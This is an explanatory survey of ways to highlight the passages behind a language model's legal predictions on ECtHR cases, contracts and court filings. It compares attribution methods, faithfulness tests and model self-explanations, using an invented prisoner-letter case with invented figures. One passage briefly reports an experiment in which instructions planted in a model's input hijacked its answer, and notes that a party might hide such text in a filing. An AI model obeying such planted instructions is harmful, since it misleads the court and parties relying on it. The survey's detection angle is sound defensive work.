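# Highlighting the text behind a language model's legal prediction: methods, faithfulness and limits

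## What it means to highlight the text behind a legal prediction

In legal prediction, a language model reads a legal document and assigns it a legal label. The label may be that the facts of a case amount to a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, or that a debt collector's court filing satisfies a statutory requirement. Because a label alone gives a lawyer little information, some systems also mark the passages on which the label is supposedly based. The marked passages form a highlight, which research papers often call a rationale. A segment is the unit that a system marks, which may be a word, sentence, paragraph or page.

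A post-hoc explanation accounts for a prediction by a model that was not built to explain itself. One common method gives each segment of text an attribution score, which estimates its influence on the prediction, and then uses the scores to choose what to highlight. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual rule, which is to highlight the segments with the top few per cent of scores. Another method is to ask a generative model for a self-explanation, in which it writes out reasons and may quote passages as evidence.

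### Cases, contracts and court filings

Much of the research uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Each judgment sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs, which researchers extract and give to a model to predict the outcome. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) assembled about 11,500 cases in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*. Cases in the training set average 43 paragraphs and about 2,400 words. The models had to predict whether the Court found any violation and, as a harder task, which articles it found the state had violated.

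*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) predicts which articles the applicant *alleged* were violated, an easier label than the outcome. The facts usually make the

complaint clear, whereas the outcome depends heavily on earlier case law. For example, a paragraph in which police officers beat the applicant suggests a complaint under Article 3, the prohibition of torture, while the applicant's year of birth doesn't suggest any article. But a passage that shows what a complaint is about may do little to show who won. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) therefore includes a task in which the model receives the allegations along with the facts, so that it has to distinguish violations from non-violations and can't rely on recognising the topic.

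The word "prediction" somewhat overstates what these tasks involve. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction* notes that court staff draft the facts section over the course of the proceedings. The published version gives the facts as the Court sees them after hearing both sides, so its wording could hint at the outcome. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, also rechecked the labels in the 2019 dataset and found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations were actually non-violations. Most of the others were inadmissible complaints, which the Court never decided on their merits. When a model trained on such data predicts "no violation", the highlighted text may partly show how the model recognises an inadmissible complaint.

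*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) provides a different kind of label, for contract review. It pairs each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 claims, for example that some obligations survive the end of the agreement. A model must decide whether the contract entails the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it. If the contract entails or contradicts the claim, the model must also pick out the evidence, usually one or two of the roughly 78 sentences and list items in an average contract. Koreeda and Manning chose whole sentences over single words so that a lawyer would have enough context to understand and check the evidence.

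Courts face a similar problem when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. The plaintiff can request a default judgment, and court staff must then check that the paperwork meets the law. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes on each debt-collection case, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues built a Default Assistant that labels requirements "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and highlights quotations and tables in the original files. For one requirement, the complaint must state the date of the debtor's last payment, a sworn declaration must substantiate that date, and the plaintiff must have sued within four years of it.

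Some of these labels depend on the absence of text. If no declaration substantiates the payment date, or a contract never mentions the claim, there may be no sentence to mark, so ContractNLI defines no evidence for its "not mentioned" label. Highlighting can't show that something is absent, and a reader who wants to confirm this still has to search the rest of the document.

### How the model arrives at a label

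An encoder classifier is a model of the BERT family, named after a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, which developers have fine-tuned to output label probabilities. Fine-tuning means adding a small output layer to a model already trained on large amounts of text, and then training the whole on labelled examples. The encoder turns the document into a list of numbers, the vector *h*. For a yes-or-no label the output layer computes

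p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. The formula squeezes any score into the range between 0 and 1. If several articles may apply at once, each gets its own probability. If the labels exclude one another, as in ContractNLI, a related formula called softmax makes the probabilities add up to one.

The original BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and most legal documents are longer. When Chalkidis and colleagues cut off the ECtHR facts at that limit in 2019, BERT scored 17 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, while tossing a coin scored 49. Their hierarchical version, HIER-BERT, scored 82. It encodes each paragraph separately and then combines the paragraph vectors into one vector for the case. The design also matters for highlights, because a paragraph that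 never reached the model cannot have influenced the label, even if a lawyer would consider it important.

A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and everything written so far. The label is part of this answer. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, instructed open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to reason step by step about ECtHR cases and contracts, name the legal authority they relied on, and end with a fixed verdict marker that a program could find. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a legal assessment of freedom-of-expression cases, with references to the numbered facts, and then a yes-or-no decision.

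In the Default Assistant, software retrieves either four or ten pages that seem relevant to a requirement, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracts quotations and tables from them. The software then searches the original file for each extract and discards any it cannot find. GPT-4.1 writes the label and a short explanation from the remaining extracts. A passage can affect the result at any of these steps, including by being left out of the retrieved pages.

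Explaining a generative model's label is harder in at least two ways. First, the label depends partly on text the model itself generated, and the user may not see all of it. In the experiments of Raina and colleagues, GPT-5.4 produced on average between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, which OpenAI billed for but did not return. Second, the case may have been in the model's training data. Raina and colleagues found in early trials that models had memorised cases, especially famous ones. They chose recent judgments to reduce the problem, though the training data may still overlap with some of them. If a model has memorised the outcome, the applicant's name could affect the label more than the facts of the case do.

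Most of the evidence on legal prediction concerns encoder classifiers. *Explainable NLLP*, by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, surveyed 40 papers on explaining legal language technology and found that most dealt with classification. The usual techniques drew on attention weights (numbers that govern how much each part of the text contributes to the network's next stage of processing), gradients, or simpler stand-in models. Encoder classifiers suit these techniques because they give one probability to explain, take little computation to rerun on an altered text, and have parameters that researchers can inspect. A commercial generative model may offer none of these advantages. Experiments are needed to show how far results from a small classifier with a fixed set of labels carry over to a large model that writes an argument.

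### What a reader may want from a highlight

A highlight may be meant to show which text caused the model's output, which text supports the conclusion in law, or which text a reader should check. Each purpose can require different passages, even though the highlights look the same.

An ECtHR case from the 2019 paper by Chalkidis and colleagues illustrates this. Police officers had beaten the applicant for several hours, and the Court found a violation of Article 3. The paper shows the attention weights of a non-BERT neural network for this case. The weights were high for the paragraphs about the beating and for words such as "concussion" and "bruises", but also for an opening paragraph that seemed irrelevant, the city name "Kharkiv" and the name of its police station. If "Kharkiv" did raise the predicted probability, a highlight of causes would have to include it, which would help expose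 a possible bias. A highlight of legal support would have to leave it out, because the name of a city does not make a beating unlawful. Somebody checking the label would also want to see any passage that counts against it, such as an official finding that the injuries had another origin, even if the model gave that passage no weight.

Chalkidis and colleagues called the attention weights "far from being justifications that legal practitioners could trust". Chalkidis (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Information Mining from Legal Texts*, again stressed the weights' limits as explanations of predicted judgments.

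Resck and colleagues similarly separate a "legal explanation" from a "model explanation". They argue that legal users need legal reasoning to assess the decision and an account of the model to detect bias. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports an output and contributive if it influenced the output. Its contributive sources are documents from the model's training data, but the same distinction applies to passages in the document under review. A passage can support a conclusion without having influenced the model, or influence the model without supporting the conclusion.

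A system's design often determines what its highlights can be used for. ContractNLI's own model has separate outputs for the label and the evidence, and it learns the evidence output from sentences marked by human annotators. Its highlights therefore approximate human judgments about which sentences support the label. They may match the text that drove the label, but the training does not require this. The Default Assistant's developers chose quotations that let court staff verify a recommendation over explanations that hint at the model's reasoning. That is a reasonable choice for a court clerk with four minutes, but the quotations do not establish why the model wrote "Satisfied". A legal citation in the model's answer does not establish this either, since Sadhu and colleagues found that naming an authority is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on it.

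### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should define and measure the two separately. In their legal example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. If the explanation points to recent violent offences but the prediction came from the defendant's postcode, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider possibly the worst combination. It gives the judge a respectable reason to rely on the prediction, whereas an odd-looking explanation might have made the judge suspicious.

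Conversely, the highlights that Namazov and colleagues obtained from a BERT model specialised in legal text did well on automatic tests of faithfulness, but a legal expert found most of them unconvincing. The expert's view alone does not show that the highlights were wrong about the model, because the model may have relied on fragments that no lawyer would accept as reasons.

Asking lawyers whether a highlight looks right therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Checking the highlight against the correct answer doesn't measure faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should show the mistake. Researchers can instead treat a highlight as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and test that claim. The usual test is ablation, in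 which they remove or mask segments, run the model again and see how its output changes. This gives two measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted label's probability when the highlight is removed, and a larger fall is better. The sufficiency gap is the fall when only the highlight is kept, and a smaller fall is better.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that highlights of this kind depend on an assumption, which they do not endorse, that different parts of the input contribute independently. They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

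### An invented case

In a made-up example, an encoder classifier reads six sentences and estimates the probability that the state violated Article 8, which protects private life and correspondence. Each sentence is one segment.

1. A prisoner wrote to his lawyer.
2. Staff opened the letter without consent.
3. The governor's log records the opening.
4. He had two earlier convictions.
5. A court dismissed his complaint.
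6. The government gave no justification.

Sentences 2 and 3 report the same event, one directly and the other through a record of it. Sentence 6 matters legally because a state may interfere with a prisoner's letters if it can justify doing so. The earlier convictions have no obvious bearing on whether the staff were entitled to open this letter.

The table gives the classifier's output for the full text and for eleven shortened versions. All the figures are invented.

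| Text given to the model | Probability of "violation" |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 |
| Without 2 | 0.85 |
| Without 3 | 0.86 |
| Without 4 | 0.90 |
| Without 5 | 0.88 |
| Without 6 | 0.70 |
| Without 2 and 3 | 0.35 |
| Without 2 and 6 | 0.60 |
| Without 2, 3 and 6 | 0.20 |
| Only 2 and 6 | 0.83 |
| Only 3 and 6 | 0.82 |
| Only 2, 3 and 6 | 0.86 |

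## Computing highlights from the model

The table gives the classifier's output for several versions of the letter case, but a highlight needs a score for each sentence, or at least a rule for choosing among them. Some methods read numbers from inside the network, so they require access to its parameters. Others only change the text and record the output. These work for any model that reports a probability, but they take many runs (a run is one pass of a text through the model). The methods measure different things, so they can mark different sentences for the same prediction.

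### Attention weights

An encoder classifier processes a text in layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors, and the attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. Each layer computes several mixtures in parallel, in units called heads.

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) reduced these weights to one score per word. BERT adds a marker token at the start of each text, and the output layer uses that token's vector. Jain and colleagues took the second-to-last layer's weights linking the marker to each of the other tokens, averaged them over the heads, and summed the weights of pieces of the same word.

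These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model computes its attention weights anyway, but they are hard to interpret. By the later layers, each token's vector already contains information from the rest of the text, so a high weight on "letter" may be due to the words "without consent" nearby. Jain and colleagues consider it misleading to display the weights over the original words as an explanation. Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether a sentence supports "violation" or counts against it.

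The quality of attention scores also varies between models. In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) added up the attention each sentence received across all layers and heads of two small generative models. They then removed the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Attention came close to the best method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

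### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. Software computes it with the backward pass used in training, which requires access to the model's parameters but takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary run. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the token's vector.

The gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the actual text. Once a model is confident, a small change may make little difference, even in the passages that made it confident. The logistic formula in the previous section has a slope of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50, 0.09 at 0.90 and about 0.01 at 0.99. This flattening at the output shrinks every token's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. But similar flattening inside the network can affect some tokens more than others.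 If the passages about the opened letter have already driven part of the network to its limit, their gradients will be close to zero.

Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline input *x′*, which should carry no information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input *x*. The score for component *i* of the input is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα,

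where *F* is the model's output for the chosen label and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text. Adding up the components of a token's vector gives one score for the token. Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, did this for BERT-family models that detect whether a sentence from a US judgment overrules earlier law. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of points, often several dozen, and computes a gradient at each.

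The scores of all the tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the baseline partly determines what they explain. If the invented classifier gives the letter case 0.90 and the baseline 0.50, the scores add up to 0.40. With another baseline that receives 0.20, they would add up to 0.70, and each sentence's share could also change. It isn't obvious which baseline suits a legal text. Namazov and colleagues describe the usual choice, a list of zero vectors, but this is not the same as a case in which nothing unlawful happened, and the points between it and the real text don't correspond to any document.

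### Leave-one-out ablation

Leave-one-out removes one segment at a time and runs the model again. A segment's score is the fall in the predicted label's probability:

score(i) = p(full text) − p(text without i).

A document of *n* segments takes *n* + 1 runs of the model, and the method needs only its output probability. In the letter case, sentence 2 scores 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and sentence 3 scores 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. Sentence 4, on the earlier convictions, scores 0. Sentence 5 scores 0.02 and sentence 6 scores 0.20.

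A highlight of one sentence would therefore mark the missing justification. Removing sentences 2 and 3 together lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.35, but a reader who saw only the highlight might conclude that opening the letter hardly mattered. Each sentence has a low score only because the other still describes the same event. Real judgments can have the same problem, because they often repeat a key fact when recounting what each domestic court said about it.

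### LIME and Shapley values

Methods that remove several segments at once can detect this kind of overlap. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) hides random sets of words and records the model's output for each altered text. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to altered texts that are closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. LIME needs only output probabilities, but a document with thousands of words requires a great many altered texts. *PoliToHFI at SemEval-2023 Task 6* (Benedetto, Koudounas et al., 2023) gives this as one reason for scoring sentences instead of tokens in Indian court judgments.

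Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are segments, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when the text contains only the set of segments *S*. For *n* segments, the value of segment *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. In words, one builds up the text by adding segments in some order and notes how much the output rises when segment *i* arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders.

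With sentences 2 and 3 as the only players and the other four held in place, there are two possible orders. If sentence 2 is added first, it raises the probability from 0.35 to 0.86, a gain of 0.51. If it is added after sentence 3, it raises the probability from 0.85 to 0.90, a gain of 0.05. The average is 0.28. For sentence 3, the gains are 0.50 and 0.04, which average 0.27. The two values add up to 0.55, which equals the drop in probability when both sentences are removed.

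The ranking changes because leave-one-out measures the effect of sentence 2 only when sentence 3 is present, while the Shapley value also counts its effect when sentence 3 is absent. The comparison with sentence 6 needs some care because sentence 6 was not a player in the Shapley calculation. Including it would require the output for the text without sentences 3 and 6, which the earlier table doesn't give. The last column below assumes that this output is 0.61, close to the 0.60 for the text without sentences 2 and 6.

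| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley, players 2 and 3 | Shapley, players 2, 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Letter opened | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.255 |
| 3. Log entry | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.245 |
| 6. No justification | 0.20 | not a player | 0.20 |

Both methods are correct about the classifier. A lawyer who wants to know whether the prediction would hold if the log entry were inadmissible needs the leave-one-out score of 0.04. But that score would mislead a lawyer who wants to know which facts produced the prediction.

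An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every possible set of segments. That means 64 outputs for six sentences, but about 8.8 trillion for the 43 paragraphs of an average ECtHR training case, so software samples a limited number of orders in which to add the segments. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some mathematical properties of Shapley values can fail for generative models, because these models usually draw their answers at random. For example, two sentences that contribute equally might receive different scores because of chance differences between answers.

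### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite for text written by a generative model. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to random ablations:

1. Split the input document into segments, usually sentences.
2. Create random versions of the document, in which each segment has an even chance of being left out.
3. For each version, calculate the probability *f* that the model would write its original response. This doesn't require the model to write anything new.
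4. Convert each probability into log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
5. Fit the linear model with lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

Lasso suits the task because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a document of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98.

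Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The models answered questions about Wikipedia articles, answered questions that draw on several documents, and summarised news, with up to 1,000 examples of each task. Even with 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, leave-one-out and a measure of textual similarity. Its scores also predicted well how further random ablations would affect the response. In a separate test, the researchers planted instructions in the input to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. This could help a court find such instructions, which a party might hide in a filing, but none of the tests used legal documents.

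A linear model can't fully represent two sentences that substitute for each other. If we fit a linear model without the lasso penalty to the log-odds of the four versions with and without sentences 2 and 3, both sentences get similar, high scores. But the fitted model predicts a probability of 0.78 when only sentence 2 is missing and 0.47 when both are missing, while the classifier gives 0.85 and 0.35. The linear model overstates the drop in probability from removing one sentence and understates the drop from removing both.

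The user also has to decide what counts as input. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) counts retrieved documents, examples in the prompt and earlier dialogue as input. If the software removes sentences only from the case file, it can't show that an example in the prompt led to the label.

### Choosing whole spans: MaRC and ISR

The methods above score each segment, after which someone must pick a cut-off. MaRC and ISR search for the highlight itself.

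MaRC, by Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, represents the highlight as a mask. Every word has a mask value λ between 0 and 1, which mixes the word's vector *x* with an uninformative vector *b*:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)b.

For *b*, Brinner and Zarrieß use the padding tokens that fill up short inputs, because a model learns in training to ignore them. A value of 1 keeps the word and a value of 0 hides it. A second, complementary text x̃ᶜ keeps what the first one hides. MaRC adjusts the mask in many small steps, guided by gradients, to minimise

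−L(x̃, c) + L(x̃ᶜ, c) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ,

where *L* is the logarithm of the probability of label *c*. The term −L(x̃, c) is low when the highlight alone leads the model to the label, and L(x̃ᶜ, c) is low when the hidden remainder does not. Ω_λ penalises long highlights. Ω_σ favours connected passages by encouraging each word's weight to spread to its neighbours.

In the letter case, these terms favour different highlights. Sentences 2 and 6 alone give a probability of 0.83, nearly as high as the 0.86 for sentences 2, 3 and 6, so the length penalty favours the shorter highlight. But when only sentences 2 and 6 are removed, the classifier still gives 0.60, because the log entry in sentence 3 remains. Removing that too lowers the probability to 0.20, which favours highlighting all three. The strength of the penalties, which the user sets, can therefore determine whether the log entry is highlighted.

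MaRC needs the model's gradients and many passes through the network for each document. It could also find a mask that exploits a quirk of the network, since networks sometimes classify meaningless inputs with high confidence. Brinner and Zarrieß try to prevent this by adding random noise during the search. When Namazov and colleagues applied MaRC to ECtHR cases, they used it to explain the label the classifier predicted. The original version used the correct label, which a system in use wouldn't have.

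Instance-specific rationale extraction (ISR) starts from the finding that no scoring method works best for every text. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) compute scores for each document with several methods, including attention, integrated gradients and LIME. They turn each set of scores into candidate highlights of different lengths, either scattered words or a continuous span. They then mask each candidate, run the model again, and keep the one whose removal changes the output most. ISR's highlights will therefore tend to do well on comprehensiveness, which also measures the effect of removing the highlighted text.

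ISR needs the same access as its component methods, plus one run for each candidate. Chrysostomou and Aletras cut the time about sevenfold on longer texts by lengthening the candidates by 2% of the text at a time instead of one token.

Their version selects a single highlight per text. Namazov and colleagues allowed several spans of at least five tokens each, since one short passage rarely decides a legal case. This produced an average of 45 spans per case, each about 13 tokens long, while MaRC produced 29 spans of about 18 tokens. The legal expert in that study found most of the spans unconvincing.

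### Long documents

Hierarchical classifiers such as HIER-BERT encode a document in chunks and combine the results with an upper network. Masking a chunk shows how much it affects the final label, but a chunk of 500 tokens is too long to be a useful highlight.

*A Hierarchical Neural Framework for Classification and its Explanation* (Prasad, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2023) presents ORSE, an algorithm that scores chunks of a document and then the sentences within them. It was tested on judgments of the Supreme Court of India. One classifier encoded the chunks with a model of the BERT family, and another with GPT-J, a generative model with 6 billion parameters. ORSE first masks each chunk in turn and records how much this raises the upper network's loss, a measure of error that grows as the predicted label becomes less probable. Within each chunk, it then masks each sentence, records the rise in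 the chunk encoder's loss, and multiplies that rise by the chunk's score. If masking a sentence raises the loss by 0.2, the sentence scores 0.10 in a chunk with a score of 0.5, but only 0.02 in a chunk with a score of 0.1. ORSE also adds a small constant to keep scores positive. It then keeps the top 20%, 30% or 40% of sentences. Ob-HEx, a later method from the same group, also masks parts of the input to explain hierarchical classifiers.

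This takes much less computation than running the whole document again for every sentence. But the sentence scores come from the chunk encoder, which the researchers trained to predict a case's outcome from one chunk at a time. If the opening of the letter and the missing justification were in different chunks, the scores couldn't reflect their combined effect. Neighbouring chunks also overlap by 90 tokens, so a sentence in the overlap remains in the text when ORSE masks one of its chunks. Its importance may then seem too low, for the same reason that leave-one-out gives sentences 2 and 3 low scores.

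Benedetto and colleagues' classifier encodes each sentence separately, so they can apply gradients, integrated gradients and leave-one-out directly to whole sentences, without the extra step.

### Turning token scores into readable segments

Many methods score every token, and software must convert those scores into something a lawyer can read. This is difficult partly because tokens aren't always words. In one of Belew's examples, a legal BERT model splits the surname Gaskill into "gas" and "kill", and highlighting only "kill" would make no sense. Belew found that differences in how the models split text explained most of the differences in their behaviour.

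Combining token scores into sentence scores requires another choice, such as whether to sum or average them. Suppose each token scores 0.01 in a 40-token sentence and 0.05 in a five-token sentence. The long sentence ranks first by total score, 0.40 against 0.25, but the short one ranks first by average. Positive and negative scores within a sentence can also cancel out, making a sentence with strong evidence on both sides appear irrelevant.

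Jain and colleagues compared two ways of selecting tokens rather than whole sentences. One takes the highest-scoring tokens wherever they occur, and the other takes the continuous span of a fixed length with the highest total score. A continuous span is easier to read, but it may include low-scoring words and miss important text elsewhere. If the length is fixed, either method highlights that much text even when the model relied on only a few words.

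Some adjustments make a highlight more useful to lawyers but less faithful to the model. Benedetto and colleagues multiply each sentence's score by 1 + β*n*, where *n* is the share of the sentence made up of legal entities, such as courts, statutes and parties, and β sets the strength of the boost. With β = 2, the score of a sentence that is half entities doubles. The researchers boost these sentences because they consider them more important to the outcome, and the boost applies whether or not the classifier used the entities.

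### Reading a label from a generative model

A generative model has no output layer for "violation", but it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer, software can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and calculate

p(violation) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.06, with the rest spread over other words, dividing 0.54 by the combined 0.60 gives "yes" a score of 0.90. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite can then use this score as they would a classifier's output.

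Some commercial models don't report these probabilities. Software can estimate them by sending the model the same question many times and counting the answers. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes this approach for a different task, identifying which model wrote a text. Small effects take many answers to measure. With 100 answers for each version of the letter case, the fall of 0.05 from removing sentence 2 would have a standard error of almost 0.05, so it could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,200 answers per version. At that precision, leave-one-out would need nearly 97,000 answers for a case of 43 paragraphs.

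Researchers can also train a simpler model to imitate the closed one and explain that model instead. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, which splits a text into sentences and compares each with prototypes, typical sentences from the training data. Each sentence contributes to the label according to its similarity to the prototypes, so the contributions are visible and add up to the prediction. ProtoSurE learns from the large model's labels and came close to its best performance with as few as 128 examples.

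The researchers tested the stand-in model on four open models and the closed GPT-4o-mini, using reviews, encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints. On the open models, it predicted the same label as the large model 89.6% of the time on average. In the other cases, it explains a label that the large model did not give. Even when the labels agree, the two models may have relied on different sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also uses a stand-in model to score sentences, and does not require fine-tuning the large model or access to its internals.

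### Attribution through written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the case file can affect the label either directly or through that reasoning. Suppose a model reads the letter case and writes, "Staff opened the letter without consent and the government has not justified this." If software removes sentence 2 from the file but leaves the reasoning in place, the probability of "violation" may hardly change, because the reasoning still contains the fact. Leave-one-out would then give the sentence a score near zero, even if the whole argument depended on it.

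*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the AttriCoT method. AttriCoT divides the input, reasoning and answer into units such as sentences, then removes each unit in turn and measures how the log probability of every later unit changes. A linear model then scores how strongly each unit influences each later one. In the letter case, the scores could show that sentence 2 strongly affects a reasoning step, which in turn strongly affects the label.

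The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. A case of 43 paragraphs with 100 steps of reasoning would take about 143 runs, none of which requires the model to write new text.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic. They removed units in order of their scores and measured how much this affected the text the model had written. AttriCoT consistently identified influential units better than an earlier sentence-masking method or asking a model which steps mattered. On one set of mathematics problems, it beat sentence masking by 15% to 30%, depending on the model.

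By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, so it can underrate facts that the file or the reasoning repeats. Multiplying the scores along a path also doesn't give a sentence's total effect on the label, because the scores measure different things. The score from the file to a reasoning step measures the effect on the probability of the step's exact wording, while the score from the step to the label measures the effect of removing the step. The method also explains only the reasoning that the model wrote. Without sentence 2, the model might have written a different argument and still found a violation.

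To measure a passage's total effect, software has to remove it and rerun the model's reasoning from the start. This captures both ways the passage can affect the label, but the answer may also change by chance, so each version needs several runs. If GPT-5.4 reasoned at the length that Raina and colleagues recorded, one run for each of 43 paragraphs would take roughly 73,000 to 150,000 tokens. When a provider withholds the reasoning, there may be no option that takes less computation, because AttriCoT needs the reasoning's text and probabilities.

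### Models that predict only from the selected text

Select-then-predict models avoid the problem of finding out afterwards which text the model used. One part of the system selects a passage, and another part predicts the label from that passage alone. Earlier systems trained both parts together, which was difficult because selecting or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice that ordinary gradient-based training can't handle directly. FRESH, by Jain and colleagues, trains them separately:

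1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and score the words with attention or gradients.
2. Use the scores to extract a short passage from each text, either directly or with a second model that learns to make the selection.
3. Train a new classifier, the predictor, on the extracted passages alone.

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH with BERT-family models on reviews, news, biomedical abstracts and reading comprehension, keeping 10% to 30% of the text. It predicted more accurately than the earlier systems. Chalkidis and colleagues applied the same general approach to ECtHR cases, selecting whole paragraphs.

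FRESH guarantees that the predictor received no words from outside the passage. This holds even if the attention or gradient scores poorly reflect what the original classifier relied on, because those scores only determine what to extract. But the guarantee covers only the new predictor, not the original classifier, so FRESH can't explain a model that a court or law firm already uses. The last step of the Default Assistant is similar, since it works only from extracts.

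The guarantee also doesn't cover how the predictor uses the passage. If the passage consists of sentences 2 and 6, the predictor might rely on the lack of consent, the lack of justification, or merely the word "government". The guarantee doesn't cover the selection either, which depends on the full text. Suppose the selecting model extracts sentence 2 when the applicant has no criminal record, but the dismissal of his complaint when he has earlier convictions. The convictions could then change the outcome by changing which passage the predictor receives, even though neither the predictor's input nor the highlight ever includes sentence 4.

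## Asking the model to quote and summarise its own evidence

The methods in the previous section need either a model's parameters or many repeated runs. Asking a generative model which passages mattered needs neither. The model writes this self-explanation one token at a time, like any other text, and no step requires it to check which passages affected the label. The self-explanation may still be faithful, but that depends on the model and the procedure, and researchers disagree about how to test faithfulness.

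### Asking after the label

In the simplest procedure, the user gives the model a document, asks for a label, and then asks which passages it based the label on. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) applies this procedure to news articles. It first asks the model whether an article contains a given sign of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. If the model correctly answers "yes", it then lists the words that support the answer.

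The wording of the second question affects the highlight. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) either let the model choose how many words to list or told it how many words human annotators had marked. On a fact-checking task, telling GPT-4 Turbo the number raised its agreement with the annotators from 29 to 43 out of 100. The length of a highlight may therefore reflect the instruction more than the amount of text the model relied on.

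The model lists its passages after it has written the label, so the list can't have influenced the label. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the prediction depends on the explanation the model wrote, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation identifies what drove the prediction. An explanation written after the label can have only explanatory faithfulness.

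A model can also justify a label that it did not predict. Fayyaz and colleagues asked each model to explain the correct label, regardless of its own prediction, and compared the words it picked with those picked by human annotators. A reader who saw only the model's list of words could not tell whether the model had predicted that label.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation together with the label may change the decision itself. A court that adds "explain your answer" to its prompt may get a different label, and the explanation can at best account for the new one.

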